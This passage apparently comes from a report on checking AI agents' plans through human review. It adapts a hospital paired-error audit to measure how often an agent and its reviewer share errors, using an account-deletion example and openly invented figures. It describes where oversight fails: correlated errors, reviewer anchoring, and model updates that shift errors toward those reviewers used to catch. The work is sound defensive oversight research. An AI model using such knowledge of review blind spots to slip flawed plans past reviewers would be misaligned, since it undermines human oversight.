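The method most relevant to shared errors is a paired-error audit, which *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposed for hospitals that want to use a language model as a check on their doctors. The doctor records a diagnosis without seeing the model's answer. The hospital gives the model the same information and scores both answers against a standard chosen in advance.

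In plan review, the agent would write a plan, and the reviewer would separately answer the question the plan depends on, such as which accounts are safe to delete. The table reuses the hospital example's numbers for 1,000 cases, with the agent in place of the model and the reviewer in place of the doctor.

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right | 845 | 80 |
| Agent wrong | 60 | 15 |

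Of 1,000 cases, the reviewer is wrong in 95 and the agent in 75. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases, but both are wrong in 15, 2.1 times as many. The reviewer is therefore wrong in only 9.5% of all cases but misses 20% of the agent's errors, even though the correlation between their errors is only about 0.10.

Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital should decide in advance how much overlap it will accept, for example no more than 1.2 times what would be expected if errors were independent, with a tighter limit for cases that could do serious harm. Meeting such a limit is very hard to demonstrate. At these error rates, a doctor and a model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, because the confidence interval is nearly always too wide. With 20,000 cases, they would pass 60%. A team that reviews 30 plans a week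 would need almost 13 years to collect that many. For such a team, the 15 cases are probably more useful than the ratio, because someone can read them and look for a common assumption.

The standard has to be independent of both the agent and the reviewer. If the account deletion is scored by a senior engineer who also believes that all customers log in, the table will record the agent and the reviewer as both right. For plans that have already run, the standard could be what happened afterwards, such as whether anyone needed a deleted account. For new plans, it could be an external check, such as the number of interface requests.

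Separate answers also don't show how reading the plan first affects the reviewer. Amoei and colleagues recommend repeating the audit with doctors using the model, citing two recent trials. In one, incorrect recommendations from a language model lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the physicians had 20 hours of training in AI. In 58 cases from the other, the model's answer included all of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered after the doctor, and 3% of the time when it answered first. Requesters who tell the agent what they believe may therefore get plans that contain more of their own errors than the audit would suggest.

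The results can also go out of date. A new version of the agent might make fewer errors overall, but the errors it no longer makes might mostly be ones that reviewers used to catch. The proposal therefore includes a new audit after any material change to the model.

The proposal is conceptual, and the hospital's numbers are invented. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published the four counts for its own cases. Nobody has shown that the audit reduces harmful errors.

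### Learning from flaws that got through

When an approved plan causes harm, the company gets a real example of a false assumption that survived review, which neither planted flaws nor estimates can supply. A report that reads "the reviewer missed a problem with the query" leaves out most of what the company could learn from that example. A useful record of the account deletion would look more like this.

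| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which assumption was false? | Anyone who uses the service logs in |
| Who held it? | The requester, the agent and the reviewer, but not the maintainer of the interface |
| Where did it come from? | The usual meaning of "inactive", and an outdated internal page |
| What would have exposed it? | A count of interface requests from the selected accounts |

The second answer is the hardest to get, because people who know how a plan turned out may sincerely remember having had doubts. A note the reviewer wrote before opening the plan is better evidence than her memory. Separating shared assumptions from deference and inattention also helps, because they need different remedies. Airport security has also struggled to identify the causes of failures. One of GAO's later recommendations to TSA, as listed by HSToday, was to clarify how staff should assign root causes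 to failed tests.

Real failures make the best planted flaws because nobody had to imagine them. Briand and colleagues used NASA documents in which researchers had put back defects that were first found in later stages of development. A company can do the same, but it has to change the setting, since everyone will remember the original failure. For example, a new plan might delete "unused" files that nobody has opened for a year, including some that a program reads every night. A reviewer who has only learned to ask about the programming interface will approve the plan, while one who has learned to ask how else something might be used has a good chance of catching the flaw.

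The company must also act on what it learns. In 2016, GAO found that TSA didn't track whether airports carried out the recommendations from its covert tests. For the account deletion, the company would correct the internal page, add interface traffic to the checks before any deletion, and put the maintainer on the list of reviewers.

Records of failures leave out those nobody noticed. To find some of them, the company can pick approved plans at random a few months after they ran and investigate what happened. If it investigates 50 and finds nothing wrong, up to about 6% of its approved plans could still be flawed. The investigators need sources that the original plan didn't use. If they look only for complaints and interface traffic, they will conclude that deleting the account with seven years of invoices did no harm.
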